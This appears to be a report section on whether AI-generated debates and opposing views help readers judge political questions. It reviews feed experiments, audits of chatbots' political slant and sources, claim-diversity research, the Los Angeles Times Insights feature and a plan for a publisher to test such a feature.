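A debate can improve factual judgements if the side that is right has better evidence and can expose its opponent's mistakes. But in a dispute over whether taxpayers should pay for other people's degrees, both sides may state every fact correctly and still disagree. The debate then doesn't show which answer is right, and a reader who keeps her opinion may have good reasons or may be stubborn. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarised topics partly for this reason.

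It is also harder to tell a strong case from a persuasive speaker when a question has no true answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models persuaded judges less when arguing for positions they did not hold, yet those arguments were rated higher in direct comparisons, particularly for clarity and relevance. With a factual claim, researchers could check which side had misled people.

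Some early evidence suggests that debates change opinions less when values are involved. In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024) had 20 people rate 16 statements from −10 to 10 before and after reading an AI debate on each. Ratings moved noticeably on misinformation, such as the claim that 5G networks are harmful, and on nonsense, such as the claim that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles. They moved little on religion, race and the economy. On abortion, nobody's rating moved by even one point. Views on abortion also barely changed in the multi-persona debate experiment.

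This is only weak evidence, because the study had 20 participants, two statements per topic and no comparison group. The participants had also seen sample debates beforehand, including one in which the AI changed its position, which may have suggested what the researchers were looking for. And people may change their rating of a nonsensical claim because they had no firm opinion to begin with, rather than because they judged the evidence well.

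Debate's protection against a misleading adviser might extend to questions of value, because an objection gives readers a reason to hesitate whether or not the question has a true answer. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning the side a single adviser takes and checking whether adding an opponent reduces the adviser's influence. Debate can improve accuracy only on the factual claims within a political dispute, and there is still little evidence that it does so on subjects where people feel strongly.

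A system could stage a debate on whether student debt forgiveness would mostly help people on low incomes, provided the evidence is open to real dispute and the reader can check the sources.

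## Evidence from social media, public chatbots and newspapers

A debate can help a reader judge a claim only if she reads the debate. People in the experiments described so far had signed up for a study and used whatever system the researchers gave them. At home, the student-debt reader can ignore a balanced tool, try it once and forget it, or choose a chatbot that agrees with her.

People seem likely to avoid AI tools that present opposing arguments. Lira Luttges and colleagues, who had people talk to an AI stand-in for the other party, cite evidence that both liberals and conservatives gave up money to avoid hearing opposing opinions. Thanksgiving dinners that crossed party lines also ended earlier than dinners within one party. But people tend to overestimate how unpleasant the other side will be, so the first use of a balanced tool may be the hardest.

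For a whole readership, what matters is

average effect on everyone offered the tool = share who use it × average effect on those who use it

If one reader in twenty opens a tool that moves its users by 0.2 standard deviations, the average effect across all readers is 0.01 standard deviations. The laboratory studies mostly estimate the effect on users and leave out how many readers would open the tool.

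### Opposing views in social media feeds

Experiments on social media partly avoid the uptake problem, because they put opposing material where people are already reading. The best known is *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). The researchers surveyed Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, then offered a randomly selected group of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media outlets and advocacy groups on the other side.

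Republicans who received the offer to follow the account became more conservative. The most cautious estimate of the shift is 0.12 points on a seven-point scale for everyone who got the offer, rising to 0.60 points for those who followed the account and read it throughout. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that shift could be due to chance.

Designers should take this evidence of backlash seriously. But the messages came from prominent partisans, who mostly write for their own supporters, and a month of their posts is very different from one sourced argument that answers a reader's question.

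Later experiments on Facebook found no such backlash. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, randomly offered American users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets and surveyed them again about two months later. News from the other side made people slightly less hostile to the opposing party but did not change their political opinions. Facebook's algorithm also showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones, even when they had subscribed to both.

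*Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that ran for three months around the 2020 US election. The researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of a random group among 23,377 users. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but they reacted at a higher rate to the like-minded posts that remained. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including dislike of the other party and ideological extremity.

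Two Twitter experiments that Lira Luttges and colleagues cite were more discouraging. One replaced people's feeds with feeds that leaned the other way. People engaged more but did not report understanding the other side any better, so engagement alone would have been a misleading measure of success. The other experiment recommended accounts with the opposing ideology, which made people less willing to talk to someone from the other party.

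Hostile wording may matter more than which side a post comes from. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used an LLM to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. For ten days, they moved those posts down or up in the feeds of 1,256 users, without adding arguments from the other side. Users' feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points out of 100, becoming warmer when they saw fewer of these posts and colder when they saw more.

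The feed experiments suggest that seeing more from the other side rarely changes opinions much and occasionally hardens them. These experiments are only a rough guide to how a chatbot would affect readers, because none of them tested an AI system that writes arguments, and people scroll past most of what is in a feed.

### How public AI systems answer political questions

Most people who get political information from AI have not chosen a tool designed for balance. In a February 2026 Pew survey, cited in Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 13% of American adults said they used chatbots to get news. Others see AI answers without looking for them. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google placed an AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary results for 93.8% of political queries.

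Several groups have audited these systems. Their audits measure what the systems produce, and none of them measured what readers believed afterwards.

Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of Google's AI Overviews on sensitive queries took a stance, compared with 5.6% of answers from Gemini, the company's chatbot model. Taking a stance is not always a fault, since some questions have a right answer, but the product that does so more often is the one people see by default.

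In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models political questions and classified the arguments in each answer as left-leaning or right-leaning. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, and just one contained only right-leaning ones. The share of left-only answers was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. It was 50% for Arya, although the right-wing platform Gab advertises that model as built on conservative principles. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

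AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that the Post queried the models through their programming interfaces, without personalisation, and limited answers to 30 words, which is barely enough for one argument on each side. In ordinary use, a model that gave one side in its first 30 words might present the other later in a longer answer. But the same limit applied to Gemini, so the differences between models are probably real even if the percentages are too high.

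A high score for balance is not always good, because a model could earn it by creating false balance. When the models were asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder also points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with the scientific consensus.

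The direction of the slant depends on the test. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a test in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. When ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were biased, they leaned left, while Grok mostly leaned right. In the Post's test, however, Grok gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. Forum AI also found factual errors in almost 36% of answers about elections. The headline figure, that 90% of election answers failed, is less informative because an answer could fail on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

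### What the systems read

An answer can sound balanced and still rest on poor or partisan sources. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) examined the sources behind AI answers about the US Senate elections. On each of the 18 days before the vote, they asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five per model, race and day, along with the searches the models ran and the pages they cited.

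Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, whereas GPT and Gemini focused on positions and rarely searched for polls. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' campaign sites, while over half of Claude's were to news. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

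Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources when given the same question on the same day. Two people who ask different chatbots about the same election may therefore read different coverage, one about who is ahead and the other about what the candidates want to do. A reader who sees mainly polls has little information to test her opinion of either candidate against, even though this difference in coverage is not partisan bias.

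Some of the sources that chatbots cite are campaign material that looks like local journalism. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested seven chatbots in September 2026 with prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. Novaknown reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, but only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site. Readers could see a name such as The Alaska Independent without learning that a political media group ran it.

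Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These figures add up to the overall 48.2%, so no answer cited partisan sites from both sides. NewsGuard attributes the imbalance partly to the progressive networks publishing far more often. Publishing a lot may therefore be enough to influence AI answers.

| Chatbot | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (Post) | Answers citing a partisan site (NewsGuard) | Most-used news outlet on Senate races (Miyazaki and Thompson) |
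|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80% | 70.8% | AP |
| Claude | 43% | 50.0% | Yahoo |
| Grok | 40% | 29.2% | New York Times |
| Gemini | 7% | 41.7% | PBS |

Gemini had by far the most balanced wording but cited partisan sites more often than Grok did, so a system's wording and sources are worth checking separately.

NewsGuard's percentages come from only 24 answers per chatbot. The prompts involved the partisan sites, so the percentages don't show how often such sites appear in election answers generally. NewsGuard also gains from the problem it reported, because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But NPR found something similar with other sites. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that ChatGPT's answers picked up sites of unknown origin aimed at key House races, while Google's products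 did not promote them.

Besides partisan American sites, chatbots also cite state-controlled media, which appeared in 35% of answers on foreign policy in Forum AI's test. Some of these citations had no connection with the question. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives the example of Claude citing China's Global Times on what form of government the United States has.

### Fewer claims than a web search

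Even with good sources, a chatbot may repeat the same familiar points to everyone. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the range of claims that 27 LLMs produced on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They used the same 200 prompts for every topic, such as a request for an essay, which produced 1.7 million responses. One model split the responses into about 70 million separate claims, and another grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated

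diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall in group i. The formula has the same form as the Vendi score, but it uses the frequency of claims instead of similarities between answers. Four equally common claims score 4. If one claim makes up 70% of the total and three others 10% each, the score is about 2.6, because most readers would meet the same claim.

The researchers also applied the measure to the top 40 Google results for each topic. Web search scored 3,110 on average, 18.7% higher than the best model, GPT-5, which scored 2,621. The true gap in diversity is probably larger, because the 40 pages were a less complete sample of what a search could find than the responses were of what a model could produce.

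Newer versions of most model families produce a wider range of claims. Giving a model retrieved web pages also widened the range, adding about 657 points to an average of 940 from memory alone. Larger models had a narrower range than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the same wording of the facts. A designer who wants uncommon arguments can't count on a bigger model to supply them.

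However, the study measured the range of claims that a population of readers would encounter across 200 answers or 40 web pages on one topic, which is more than any one person would read. A single balanced answer could serve one reader better than the first two web pages they open. The measure also does not account for whether the claims are true, and a wide range of claims may all favour one side.

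### The Los Angeles Times's opposing views

In March 2025, the Los Angeles Times began showing readers AI-generated opposing views through a feature called Insights. The feature covers articles in the paper's Voices category, which includes opinion columns, editorials and other commentary. The paper developed it with two AI companies, Particle and Perplexity (Deseret News, 2025). The paper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, wanted its opinion pages to reflect more than one side, and said a single side would make "an echo chamber" (Euronews, 2025). His critics accused him of trying to please President Trump.

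A Los Angeles Times reader who clicks the Insights button gets a political label for the article, such as "center-left", then a summary of its argument and an opposing view. The newspaper's *L.A. Times Insights* says that the views come from a variety of sources and that the editorial staff do not create the analysis.

Within hours, Insights had added a note to a column about the Ku Klux Klan's past influence in Anaheim, California. The note said some local accounts had presented the Klan of the 1920s as a response to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement" (quoted in The Daily Beast's *MAGA Newspaper Owner's AI Bot Defends KKK*). The paper removed Insights from that column but kept it on others.

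The sentence went on to say that these accounts minimised the Klan's ideological threat, so it can be read as a criticism of them. Dayton Daily News' *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* reports that some people at the paper thought the backlash inaccurate and overblown. They have a point about the sentence, but the main problem was where it appeared. Readers will take almost anything under a heading for different views as a case for the other side. The system looked for an opposing view to a column that did not need one, and no editor had to approve the result.

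Less notorious examples have the opposite weakness and would be easy for a reader who agreed with the columnist to dismiss. Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025) quotes an opposing view, on a column about refugees and citizenship, that restrictions are "framed as correcting alleged exploitation of immigration loopholes". The words "framed as" and "alleged" distance the response from the argument it is presenting. On cuts to the American weather and ocean agency, the AI noted that Trump's supporters see them as part of a wider effort to shrink government, but it gave no reason that might persuade anyone.

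The political label may not help either. In an experiment by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues, people wrote better replies to a counterargument when its author had no party label. Telling readers that a column is "center-left" before they see the reply may lead them to judge by party.

The newspaper's website still described Insights as a working feature in July 2026. In *A letter to readers*, Soon-Shiong (2025) gave audience engagement as one aim, which the newspaper could measure from clicks alone. It is unclear whether the newspaper has published figures on how many readers press the button or what they think afterwards. Such figures would be more useful than another small laboratory study, because these readers are free to ignore the feature.

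### A test plan for a publisher

Suppose a newspaper wants to test showing an opposing view beside a column in favour of cancelling student debt. It should randomly assign readers, rather than articles, to groups. One group would see the column alone, a second would also see a button that opens a short opposing case written by AI, and a third would see that case already open below the column. A fourth could get a link to an opposing column by a human writer, to test whether the AI does better than this cheaper alternative. Readers should stay in the same group for two or three months, because early clicks may only reflect curiosity.

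Before the launch, editors should read a sample of the AI's text and list the subjects on which the feature should not appear.

Voluntary uptake is the share of readers shown the button who open the opposing case. The publisher should also find out what those readers already believed, because some of them may have disagreed with the column from the start. If the column supports cancelling student debt, and 8% of readers who oppose cancellation press the button but only 2% of those who support it do, the feature mostly gives people arguments for what they already believe. To check, the publisher could ask some subscribers about student debt a few weeks earlier, in a survey that covers many other subjects.

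The publisher should count time on the opposing text only while it is on the screen, and adjust for the text's length. Because readers may linger to find faults, a small sample should also write down the best case against the column, to show whether they learned anything from the opposing text.

The useful measure of return visits is how many people who opened the feature once open it again the third or fourth time they see it. The publisher should also compare total visits and cancelled subscriptions across the groups, because a feature that drives readers away won't last, even if it makes those who stay fairer.

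Effects weeks later are the hardest to detect. With two equal groups, an 80% chance of finding a true difference at the usual 5% threshold requires roughly

people per group = 16 / (difference in standard deviations)²

If the feature moves its users by 0.2 standard deviations and everyone uses it, 400 survey replies per group are enough. If only one reader in ten uses it, the difference between the groups falls to 0.02, and the publisher needs 40,000 replies per group. Comparing people who pressed the button with people who didn't would be easier but misleading, because the two sets of people probably differed from the start.

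A better approach is to randomise after the click, giving half the people who press the button the opposing case and the other half a plain summary of the column. Both groups chose to click, so 400 people in each would again be enough to detect the same effect. The result would apply only to people who press such buttons, which is the right group for an optional feature. The survey should follow four to six weeks later and, as in Walter's trial, look unconnected with the feature. The publisher should check that similar numbers of people in each group reply.

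The publisher should decide beforehand what would count as backlash, such as readers moving further from the opposing view than the comparison group does, feeling colder towards people who hold it, or trusting the newspaper less. The publisher should also examine supporters and opponents of cancellation separately, because an average can hide a reaction on one side, as it could have in Bail and colleagues' experiment. Complaints arrive much sooner than survey results, and if they cluster around one kind of article, the publisher can withdraw the feature from those articles and continue the rest of the test.
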